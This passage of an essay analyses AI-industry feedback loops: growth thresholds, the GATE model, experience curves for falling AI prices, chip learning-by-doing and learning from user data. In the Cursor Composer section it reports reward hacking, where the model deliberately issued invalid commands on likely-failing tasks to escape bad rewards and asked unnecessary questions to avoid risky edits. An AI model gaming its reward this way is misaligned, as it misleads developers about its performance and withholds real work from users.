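Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by taking the exponential of Epoch AI's capabilities index. A constant yearly gain in the index then counts as exponential growth, and a rising yearly gain counts as acceleration. This convention is reasonable, but others are possible.

### Delays, haste and wear

Revenue doesn't become working chips overnight. If the delay is L years, today's progress depends on what capability was L years ago:

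growth rate of A = kA(t−L)^(mn) × A(t)^(−d)

When A grows steadily at rate G, its value L years ago was smaller by a factor of exp(−GL), so

G = kA^(mn−d) × exp(−mnGL)

The power of A is the same as without a delay, so the threshold is still mn = d. The last factor is less than 1, so it slows the loop. If mn and d are both 1 and capability would grow at 50% a year without a delay, a one-year delay reduces this to 35% and a two-year delay to 28%.

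Above the threshold, a fixed delay of L years removes the singularity. Progress over the next L years depends on money that developers have already spent, and as long as d is positive, a finite amount of money can buy only finite progress in that time. Capability therefore never reaches infinity, but it still accelerates. Eventually the number of digits in A grows by a factor of about mn/d in every delay period.

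*GATE* cites an estimate that new chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. A single developer can move faster by buying chips that would have gone to someone else, but the whole industry can't. Investors can also shorten the delay by paying for chips before the revenue arrives.

Building quickly also costs extra. In *GATE*, the cost of adding chips rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, so when expansion is already fast, doubling the budget speeds it up by less than 41%. This extra cost depends on the chip stock's percentage growth rate, so for chips of a given quality, it slows the loop without moving the threshold, much as a delay does.

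Chips also wear out or become obsolete, at about 30% a year in *GATE*. Jafari and colleagues include wear in a loop where capital buys more capital, which in simplified form is

dK/dt = rK^ζ − δK

Here K is the stock of capital, r is the strength of reinvestment and δ is the share of capital lost to wear each year. A singularity requires ζ to exceed 1 and K to start above a critical size. Below that size, wear outpaces reinvestment and the stock shrinks, even though the loop would accelerate at a larger scale.

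### How the loops add up

An AI developer may have several loops running at once, and none of them has to pass the threshold alone. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for the combination. They separate capability from algorithmic efficiency, and model capability as the product of efficient algorithms, training compute and data. With some of their terms grouped together, growth in algorithmic efficiency is self-accelerating if

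rα/d + ns + mnα/d > 1

The first term is the research-automation loop, where r measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to more capable AI, and α measures how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. The second is revenue spent on training compute and data, where s measures how strongly capability responds to them. The third is revenue spent on compute for research, where m measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to it. If the terms were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, no loop would accelerate on its own, but the three together would. Without the first two terms, and with α set to 1, the condition is again mn > d.

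The condition rests on two main assumptions. The first is that purchases of compute and data rise in proportion to output, so a developer with 10% more revenue buys 10% more of both. The second, which applies when output means one firm's revenue, is that those purchases don't noticeably raise the price of chips or data. This second assumption is safer for a small developer than for the whole industry.

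Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the research-automation loop. They calculate that this loop would be self-accelerating on its own if each extra point on Epoch AI's index made research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. The models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, so this comes to about 9% a point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. On these figures the first term is at most about 0.6, so the two revenue terms would have to add at least 0.4 for the total to reach 1. Estimating those terms requires five more elasticities, and Cunningham and colleagues leave this for later work, partly because they expect loops through the wider economy to be slower.

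Their condition draws on a more general model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* The model is a network of research sectors in which progress in one sector raises productivity in others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. The test for explosive growth uses a table of how strongly each accumulating input speeds up the growth of every other. Growth explodes if the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, exceeds 1. In a simple simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent it if tasks were automated fast enough.

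The six years start from an assumed level of automation, so they don't predict when, or whether, AI will reach it. The simulation also combines technological and economic feedback, so we can't tell from a fast result how much of the speed came from revenue.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* uses qualitative arguments to roughly estimate the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration alone after AI takes over AI research: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. Chip production has the best odds, but it needs a great deal of money and new construction, so it is also exposed to the delays above.

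### Training once and deploying many times

A developer pays to train a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that twice the compute yields more than twice the output. The argument needs two assumptions. With a given model, twice the inference compute produces twice the output. And developers can trade the two kinds of compute against each other, so that ten times the training compute reduces the inference compute needed for the same output by a factor of 10^c. Together they imply that

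output ∝ inference compute × (training compute)^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with wide uncertainty. If so, a developer that doubles both kinds of compute produces four times as much, because it runs twice as many copies and each copy does twice as much with the same compute.

Epoch AI then imagines an economy in which AI systems make chips and chips run AI systems. The chips never wear out, and all output goes into making more of them, so growth accelerates to a singularity. Epoch AI explains informally that each doubling of the chip stock doubles training compute. In its equations, however, when c is 1, each doubling eventually raises training compute by only about 41%, and the growth rate rises by the same proportion. The economy therefore accelerates more gradually than the informal explanation implies.

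For a company that has to sell its output, the result again depends on customer demand. Epoch AI sets price effects aside, but if the industry produces four times as much, it will probably have to charge less. With a price elasticity of 2, selling four times as much requires halving the price, so revenue only doubles, as compute does. Revenue grows faster than compute only if the elasticity exceeds (1 + c)/c, which is 2 when c is 1. One company can do better for a while by taking customers from its rivals.

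The trade-off between training and inference typically spans only a few factors of ten, although Epoch AI shows that increasing returns still hold if developers keep the two kinds of compute within a fixed range of each other. Increasing returns must eventually stop, because if output per chip kept rising, a model would at some point produce a token with less than one arithmetic operation, which is impossible. The argument therefore supports increasing returns only for some number of doublings, which depends on the task.

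The same mechanism appears in models of whole economies. If AI can replace human workers, investment can expand the workforce as easily as it expands factories. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that standard research-based growth models then tend to produce explosive growth. In these models, growth explodes even if doubling all workers and capital, with technology held fixed, multiplies output by only 1.6, because research improves technology enough to make up the shortfall.

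### GATE

*GATE* combines most of these pieces in one simulation of the world economy. Investment buys chips and pays for research on hardware and software. More training compute lets AI perform a larger share of the tasks that people do, until it can perform all of them. Inference compute supplies "digital workers" for those tasks, and the economy reinvests part of the extra output in AI. Bottlenecks remain while people must still do some tasks. The result depends on all these parts together, so there is no single threshold to check.

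In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) announcement, the simulated economy invests more than 10% of world output in compute, about 50 times the level when the announcement was published. While automation is under way, economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Even with modest returns to research, the economy builds enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks.

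Much of this follows from how Epoch AI set up the model. The model assumes that enough compute and innovation can eventually automate any task, and that AI can replace people without extra equipment such as robots. It also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would speed up growth. Epoch AI says that the results depend on such assumptions and aren't its forecasts, and it considers the numbers much less reliable than the general pattern.

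Investment decisions in *GATE* have little to do with revenue. A single planner chooses investment for the whole world to maximise the long-run value of consumption. In the standard version, the planner foresees the future perfectly, so it invests heavily in anticipation of AI's later value, before AI produces much. A real developer has to persuade customers or investors to pay. *GATE* shows how a loop through the whole economy could accelerate if people invested as the planner does, but it does not test whether sales to customers would fund that investment.

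With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, which Epoch AI's announcement lists as an unrealistic prediction. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports a similar result, an "optimal" investment of $25 trillion for 2025, and takes it as a sign of how much the world could be underinvesting. It also warns that adding bottlenecks to make the model's results less extreme could amount to forcing a preferred answer. That concern is fair, but leaving bottlenecks out also affects the answer. A gap this large between the planner and real investors could mean that investors are missing an enormous opportunity, or that the model overstates how certain the opportunity is.

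### What a singularity in a model means

When an equation predicts infinite output on a certain date, at least one of its assumptions must fail before then. In the ten-year example, cumulative production has grown a hundredfold after nine years and a millionfold less than four days before the predicted date. By that point it is doubling in about a day, but building a chip factory takes well over a year.

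Demand would usually stop sustaining the loop much sooner. With a learning rate of 20% and an elasticity of 4, the production loop is above its threshold. After ten doublings of cumulative production, the price has fallen by almost 90% and customers are spending about 800 times as much a year. An industry that began with $100 billion in yearly sales would have about $81 trillion, most of the world's output. Customers would run out of money, so the elasticity would have to fall.

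The predicted date of a singularity is also sensitive to small changes in be. With a starting growth rate of 20% a year, the production loop reaches infinity in 10 years if be is 1.5, in 50 if it is 1.1 and never if it is 1. Nobody can measure an elasticity precisely enough to tell whether be is 1.1 or 1. The equation can show whether growth speeds up while its assumptions hold, but how long the speedup lasts depends on limits outside the equation.

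Some models include those limits. In *GATE*, research slows as hardware and software approach their maximum efficiency. Once half of the possible doublings in efficiency have happened, the growth rate is half what it would otherwise be. *GATE* also caps usable compute at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, roughly what the most efficient chips of today's basic type could do with 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. Jafari and colleagues show how limits on a data centre's power, cooling and data transfer can rule out runaway growth there.

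A loop can also weaken long before it reaches a physical limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" that might occur if AI speeds up only some parts of research. Suppose that training requires two processes, each using half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute a thousandfold would reduce the total by just under half. Progress could accelerate for a while and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the second process.

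## Whether falling AI prices follow an experience curve

The production loop can speed up AI progress only if serving more AI makes it cheaper to serve. AI prices have fallen far faster than solar module prices, which dropped about 12% a year. But AI prices might have fallen just as fast if companies had sold far fewer tokens.

### How fast prices have fallen

An analyst can track the price of a fixed capability by finding the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score at each date. Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, did this for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In November 2021 only OpenAI's GPT-3 could score 42%, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later a much smaller model reached the same score for $0.06 per million tokens, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year.

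Epoch AI repeated the exercise with six benchmarks in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, for example, fell by a factor of 40 a year. The steepest declines were in the most recent year of data, and Epoch AI doubted that they would last.

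Prices per token can mislead, because a reasoning model may charge less per token and then use many more of them. Gundlach and colleagues therefore priced whole benchmark runs, multiplying the tokens each model used by what they cost at the time. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and estimated how fast the price fell at a given score:

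| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The last interval is wide enough to include rising prices. The average also hides large differences by score level. In science, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold.

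Epoch AI has since moved to a similar estimate, a fall of "very roughly" 5 to 10-fold a year. In February 2026 it wrote that its older estimate wasn't ideal evidence, because it left out reasoning models and was unusually vulnerable to developers tuning their models to the tests. Its newer example uses FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 a small OpenAI reasoning model used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. By December a newer model needed 5 million. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

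Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports much slower declines. Du sorted 60 prices from 2020 to 2026 into three classes and found that prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-range ones, which are annual declines of 47% and 36%. These figures don't hold capability fixed. Du also defines the classes by price, so a model that becomes cheap enough moves to a lower class, and the class trends miss part of the decline. The trends also fit the data loosely, explaining 19% of the variation in the economy class and 31% in the mid-range.

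### Flagship prices and chip rents

The best models haven't become steadily cheaper. Among the models Du classes as flagships, time explains only 3% of the variation in price. OpenAI's leading model in late 2024, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch. GPT-4.5 followed a few months later at $150. *Model release exhaustion*, by the investor Tunguz, puts the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in August 2026 at about $20 per million tokens. Six popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, averaged $0.50 and delivered about 77% of the frontier's performance.

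Customers who want the best available answer also pay for more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-setting model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

The rent on AI chips has both fallen and risen. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, reported that the hourly rent on Nvidia's H100 had fallen from a peak of $8 to around $3. The rent on a one-year H100 contract then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Demand for coding agents had jumped, and memory prices had risen so sharply that some operators delayed or abandoned new servers. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median posted rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06, though the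 mix of listings changed over that time. Around the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply.

The cumulative number of H100s produced can only go up, so an experience curve can't explain a rising rent for the same chip. Rents depend on scarcity as well as on what a chip costs to make. Still, the 38% rise in rent in 2026 was small compared with the other influences on AI prices. At a fivefold yearly decline, the price of a given capability halves in about five months, which more than offsets the rise.

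### What makes a given capability cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues split the decline into three parts. They start from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to host these models, so their prices should stay close to cost. If prices for all models fall faster than prices for open-weight ones, the difference probably reflects shrinking profit margins. They then assume that chips of a given performance get 30% cheaper each year, and attribute whatever remains to algorithms. Their estimates imply these factors, which multiply together:

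| Source of the yearly decline | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Thinner margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Everything else ("algorithms") | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The assumption about chips looks reasonable, since an H100 rental index that Crosley cites fell at about the same pace between September 2024 and June 2025. The split between margins and algorithms is less certain, because the confidence intervals for open-weight models run from about 2 to 10, wide enough that margins may have contributed nothing. The choice of models also matters. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only the record-setting ones, the science price didn't fall at all after they adjusted for cheaper chips.

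An earlier study by the same team, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues' *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, removed the effect of chips in a different way. It compared what hosts charged for old and new open-weight models on a single date, when current chips were available for all of them. Depending on the method, newer models were 3 to 12 times cheaper for each year of difference in age. Du, by contrast, attributes almost all of the price decline to software and design rather than chips, but doesn't show the calculation.

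The "algorithms" factor covers several kinds of improvement, and they don't all depend on the same thing.

Smaller models probably account for much of the price decline. The cost of producing a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the model's internal settings) that the chip has to use. Appenzeller notes that by 2024 a 1-billion-parameter model could outperform a 175-billion-parameter model from three years earlier. Gartner (2026) expects the cost of running a model with a fixed size of one trillion parameters to fall by over 90% between 2025 and 2030. That is about 1.6-fold a year, far below the 5- to 10-fold annual decline at fixed capability, which gives a sense of how much model size matters.

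Developers shrink models in several ways. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate a large one. They can also divide a model into specialised parts and use only some of them for each token, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with a model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. A third method is to train a small model for longer. According to Druva, a data-security company, about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the best performance for a fixed training budget, but Meta trained one of its small Llama 3 models on about 1,900 per parameter. The extra training pays off if the developer expects to serve the model billions of times. All these methods came out of research, and although the last also depends on expected sales, none requires the developer to have served any tokens already.

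Lower precision also saves money. Appenzeller expected developers to cut the storage for each parameter from 16 bits to 4, which makes a chip at least four times as productive. They can't keep cutting bits for long, because only two more halvings would bring them to a single bit.

Serving software has a stronger link to volume. A chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory each time it produces a token. If it handles many requests together, it can fetch the parameters once for all of them, so a busy provider pays less per token. But this is an economy of scale, which depends on current demand and would disappear if the customers left. Other software improvements come from published research that any host can adopt. Engineers may also discover savings by watching real traffic. Learning by doing in Wright's sense seems most plausible there, but none of these price studies measures it.

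Models can also use fewer tokens per answer. Epoch AI gives the example of Anthropic, which made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between two versions released in 2025. Users' complaints about slow or expensive answers might prompt such work, but the developer still has to train the model differently.

Margins depend on competition. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimates gross margins of 83–89% on Anthropic's leading models. If that's right, Anthropic could cut those prices six- to ninefold before they fell below the cost of serving the models. A cut that large would equal about one year's price decline at recent rates, and the margin can be used up only once. Rivals can force such cuts fairly quickly, since the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026, according to Epoch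 AI.

### Learning by doing in chip factories

Chips are the part of AI with the best evidence of learning by doing. Many chips from a new production line are defective, and the share that work, called the yield, rises as engineers find and fix the causes. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured the effect in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), using quarterly data on seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. The learning rate averaged 20%. A firm learned about three times as much from making another chip itself as from a rival making one, and it learned as much from rivals abroad as from rivals at home.

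Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of chips did little to lower the cost of the next. This limits how much the production loop can do for AI. If a factory raises its yield from 50% to 95%, the cost per working chip falls by nearly half, but yield then has almost no room to improve until a new generation arrives. Most of the long-run decline in the cost of computing has come from moving to new generations.

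Even within a generation, making more chips may not be enough to lower costs. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that yields improved because firms deliberately worked on them, and that introducing a new process drew engineers away from improving the old ones. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) reported preliminary estimates of learning by doing that were positive but smaller than economists commonly believe.

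Recent AI chip prices are also better explained by new designs than by accumulated production experience. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, even though sales of AI computing power were growing severalfold a year. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Because these figures reflect prices rather than costs, Nvidia may have learned to make chips more cheaply during the flat period and kept the savings.

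### The learning rate that AI prices imply

Suppose that the price of a fixed capability falls tenfold a year and that the cumulative number of tokens served also grows tenfold. Wright's law then fits with

b = ln 10 / ln 10 = 1

so each doubling of cumulative tokens halves the price, a learning rate of 50%. If cumulative tokens grow a hundredfold instead, b is ln 10 / ln 100 = 0.5, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.5), or about 29%. Other plausible inputs give a wide range:

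| Yearly fall in price | Yearly growth in cumulative tokens | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 77% |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 50% |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | 29% |
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 38% |
| 5-fold | 100-fold | 22% |

If these were true learning rates, a rate of 50% would make the production loop accelerate with any price elasticity above 1. A rate of 29% would require an elasticity above 2, which is still much lower than the 3.1 required at a rate of 20%.

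But the calculation doesn't depend on anyone learning from serving tokens. If chip designers and AI researchers would have cut the price tenfold a year even with nobody using their models, and usage grew tenfold a year because people were discovering chatbots, the fitted learning rate would still be 50%, as Sahal's identity implies.

Lower prices also increase use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "lower prices lead to much more use" (quoted in Willison, 2025). a16z's *Charts of the Week* makes the same argument with data showing that the average price paid fell from about 90 to 50 cents per million tokens while the number of tokens processed nearly doubled. If the fall in price caused all of the growth in use, the price elasticity of demand is about 1.2. Someone could also read the same numbers as an experience curve in which doubling output cuts the price by more than 40%. The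 average price paid can also fall without any provider cutting prices, if customers move to cheaper models.

Another problem is how to measure experience. If it is counted in tokens, a reasoning model that writes ten times as many tokens per answer adds ten times as much experience without completing any more tasks. And if the price is for GPT-4's level of performance, it isn't obvious whether to count experience with models at that level or with all models, or whether to count it at one company or across the industry.

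The history of that price gives some reason to doubt that experience within one company was decisive. These are the models that successively became the cheapest to match GPT-4's original score on the science questions, in Epoch AI's data:

| Date | Model | Developer | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | $15.00 |
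| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Mistral | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | Microsoft | $0.12 |

OpenAI had the largest share of the market by Du's estimates, yet four other developers took the record in turn. Each new model was cheap when it came out, before it had served many customers. The industry may still have learned collectively, since engineers change jobs and read one another's papers. But this pattern resembles competition in research more than a factory getting better at making one product.

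### Public attempts to apply Wright's law

Several writers have tried to fit an experience curve to AI. In a blog post from early 2025, Huijzer estimated AI's learning rate at 77%. This is the average yearly fall in price from $20 per million output tokens in early 2023 to about $1 two years later. The estimate doesn't use cumulative tokens, so it is a time trend rather than an experience curve. Huijzer extrapolated it to predict that leading models would cost $0.24 per million output tokens by January 2026 and $0.05 a year later. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 cost about $20, more than 80 times the prediction for that January. Huijzer's price series ended with inexpensive models such as DeepSeek V3, so it was a poor guide to what the most capable models would cost.

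Huijzer estimates that the cost of a calculation on computer chips falls 40% a year while factory capacity grows 6%. Treated as an experience curve, these figures give an exponent of 8.8 and a learning rate of 99.8%, which is as absurd as the result for American milk. Factory capacity is the wrong unit, because a modern factory fits far more computing power onto the same area of silicon. Counting calculations instead would show much faster growth in output and give a much lower learning rate. Measuring AI output in tokens has the same problem as measuring chip output by factory capacity.

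The website Live in the Future compares AI with solar panels and batteries and calls AI's cost curve the steepest. But its figure for AI is a decline per year, while its figures for solar panels and batteries are declines per doubling of production. The AI figure is wrong too, since a fall from $60 to $0.60 in 16 months is about 97% a year, not 99.4%. The cheaper model also scored more than four points lower on the general-knowledge test.

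Metavert's *Wright's Law* goes further and treats the causal claim as settled: "cumulative deployment drives costs down the learning curve". It describes AI companies as setting low prices now to build volume. That strategy makes sense if a company's own experience lowers its costs. If costs fall because of research that rivals can copy, the company loses money on early sales and gains no lasting cost advantage.

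### Data that could separate the explanations

The wartime studies worked because demand changed for reasons unrelated to cost, and because factories kept making the same design. AI offers similar opportunities. Many companies host identical open-weight models, and some of them serve far more tokens than others. A popular launch can also multiply one company's traffic within days. The competing explanations predict different things:

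| Source of savings | After a sudden rise in demand | If demand then falls back | Hosts running the same model on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Cost falls as total output builds up | Savings remain | The host with more past output is cheaper |
| Scale | Cost falls as chips fill up with requests | Cost rises again | The busier host is cheaper |
| Research | Cost falls later, if extra revenue funds more research | Savings remain | The host with better software is cheaper |
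| Passing time | No change in the trend | No change in the trend | No difference |

Practice and research produce similar results in the first two tests, so a researcher would also need to know how much each host spends on engineering.

A test for an experience curve should measure a physical quantity, such as seconds of chip time per token at a given quality. Prices would give the wrong answer, because a surge in demand can make chips scarce and push prices up. Tunguz reports that the rent on Nvidia's B200 rose 114% in six weeks in spring 2026, and that such jumps have tended to accompany major model releases since September 2025. Researchers who looked at prices after those releases might wrongly conclude that experience makes AI more expensive.

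Price lists aren't much help for closed models either. Gundlach and colleagues found that developers almost never change a closed model's price after launch, so any savings from practice widen the margin instead of lowering the price. Open-weight models are more promising. In Epoch AI's data, the lowest price for Llama 2-7B, a small model from Meta, fell from $0.20 to $0.13 between December 2023 and April 2024, although the model hadn't changed. Better software, cheaper chips, higher chip utilization, practice or thinner margins could each explain the drop. The hosts' records of traffic and chip use could help narrow down the cause, but Du, for one, had no sales volumes and had to estimate market shares indirectly.

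### Cheaper old capability and a higher frontier

In an example from Epoch AI, a complex software task costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it, and the cost falls tenfold each year, to $500 after two years. The lower cost alone would not make the best AI systems more capable.

Lower prices can result from frontier progress without causing it. Distillation trains a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one, so each advance at the frontier makes the next round of cheap models possible. If developers stopped improving their best models, they could keep lowering the price of existing abilities for a while. Epoch AI suspects they would eventually reach a minimum size below which a model can't do general work well, and notes that heavily distilled models already seem more brittle than you would expect from their benchmark scores.

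Some of the progress in benchmark scores also comes from spending more per answer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run fixed, progress on the science questions was about half as fast among the models with the best combinations of score and price. Holding cost fixed made much less difference in mathematics and software. It made no difference among the seven models that set outright records in science, but seven models are too few for a firm conclusion.

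## Learning from use: data, feedback and operating experience

Customers can also improve AI directly, because how they use a product shows the developer where it works and where it fails.

### From a user's action to a better model

The developer first records what the system did and how the user responded. The response might be a rating, but it is often something the user would have done anyway, such as keeping or deleting a piece of code. The developer then filters out private, repetitive or uninformative records and turns the rest into training material. A good answer can become an example to imitate. A user's reaction can become a reward, a number that reinforcement learning uses to make similar behaviour more or less likely. A failure can become a test case or a practice task. After training, the developer checks that the new version hasn't become worse in some other way before releasing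 it.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has described this process in unusual detail. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

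0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so training pushes the model to make no suggestion when the chance of success is lower. The method needs data from the version being trained, because reactions to an older version reflect different suggestions. Cursor therefore released updates to users throughout the day, and each cycle of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

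Engineers can also improve a product without retraining the model. If they see in the logs that a coding agent often fails to find the right file, they can give it a better search tool or rewrite its standing instructions. These fixes are quick, but they don't improve the model itself, and a stronger model may make them unnecessary.

Published results often combine gains from user feedback with gains from other improvements. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that programmers accepted 12% more of the suggestions from its Copilot assistant, which also produced tokens three times as fast. Developer feedback guided the work, but the figures don't separate its contribution from that of better training methods or faster software. Use also helps companies choose between models. GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month for a related feature and tries the most promising on a small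 share of live requests.

### What coding products gained

Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day when Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described it. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Programmers got about as much useful help as before, with fewer interruptions. This improvement mostly reflects better decisions about when to make a suggestion, and is little evidence that the model got better at writing code.

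Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into a new version in about five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, and we can't tell how quickly the loop produced them without knowing how many cycles they took.

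Simulated programming tasks were still the main way of training Composer. A simulator can reproduce a computer quite faithfully but is much worse at reproducing the person giving the instructions, so live use has the most to add there. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training to improve the model's knowledge and underlying coding ability, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor attributed Composer 2.5's improvement to more training, more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods. Composer 2.5 was also built on an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so much of its ability came from a company that didn't have Cursor's users.

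Training on user reactions can also teach a model the wrong behavior. Cursor at first discarded records in which its Composer model issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad reward. At another point, it learned to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers had to correct the reward in both cases, as ten times as many users would only have made the model learn these behaviors faster.

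In July 2026, Cursor's data went into a larger model, Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The training used trillions of tokens from real sessions between programmers and AI agents, according to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the model beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models in SpaceXAI's own comparisons, but not their largest and latest. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor the next month (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). SpaceX was also buying a business and its staff, so the price doesn't show what the data were worth. But Cursor (2026) said the deal would give it the computing power to build stronger models, which suggests plentiful user data had not been enough.

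### What developers may train on

Privacy terms restrict developers' ability to learn from use most for business customers. In 2025, OpenAI's terms let it train on conversations from individual ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, but excluded business customers and API users by default. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that consumers could choose whether to let it train on their chats, but also excluded commercial customers. A developer may therefore be able to train on a student's essay but not on a bank's internal work, which could teach a model much more about how people do paid jobs. Customers that hold such records can negotiate over their use.

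### Why similar data are worth less and less

Suppose users accept a certain kind of suggestion 25% of the time. The developer's estimate of that rate has a standard error of 0.43 percentage points after 10,000 trials and 0.043 points after a million. A hundred times as much data makes the estimate ten times as precise, but no user would notice the difference.

More data keeps helping with rare cases much longer than with common ones. A service that handles 400 million requests a day encounters a one-in-a-million case 400 times a day. A rival with 1% of the traffic encounters it four times a day, so it needs 100 days to collect as many examples as the larger service collects in one.

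Car makers have the same problem, because most driving is uneventful. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, described 221 triggers that picked out potentially informative moments from customers' cars, such as a disagreement between the radar and the cameras. The team ran the system silently in the cars, collected its mistakes and retrained it. After seven rounds, the team had a million ten-second clips. The fleet was valuable mainly because it was large enough to encounter unusual events.

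*A Model of the Data Economy* (2021), by Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp, models this loop by treating data as a by-product of sales that helps a firm make better predictions. A small firm can have increasing returns for a while, because better predictions raise sales and sales produce more data. But prediction error can't fall below zero, so data alone can't sustain growth in the long run.

*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, 2023) distinguishes learning across users from learning within one user's account. Training the next model on many customers' corrections improves it for everyone. When an assistant remembers how one customer likes reports written, only that customer benefits, but they would have to teach a rival's assistant those preferences again if they switched. How long a leader stays ahead depends on the shape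 of the learning curve. When improvement levels off early, a competitor with a modest number of customers can offer nearly the same quality.

The use loop has the same threshold as the production loop. If quality grows as cumulative use to the power b, and yearly use grows as quality to the power n, the loop accelerates only if bn exceeds 1. For example, if a hundredfold increase in cumulative use doubles quality, b is 0.15. A 1% improvement in quality would then have to raise yearly use by more than 6.6% for the loop to accelerate. Some products may achieve this early on, but none can once most potential users have joined.

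### Whether general ability requires deployment

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems that automate AI research couldn't become better than people at almost everything soon afterwards without a lot of help from customers. Many AI researchers expect them to do it with little such help. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

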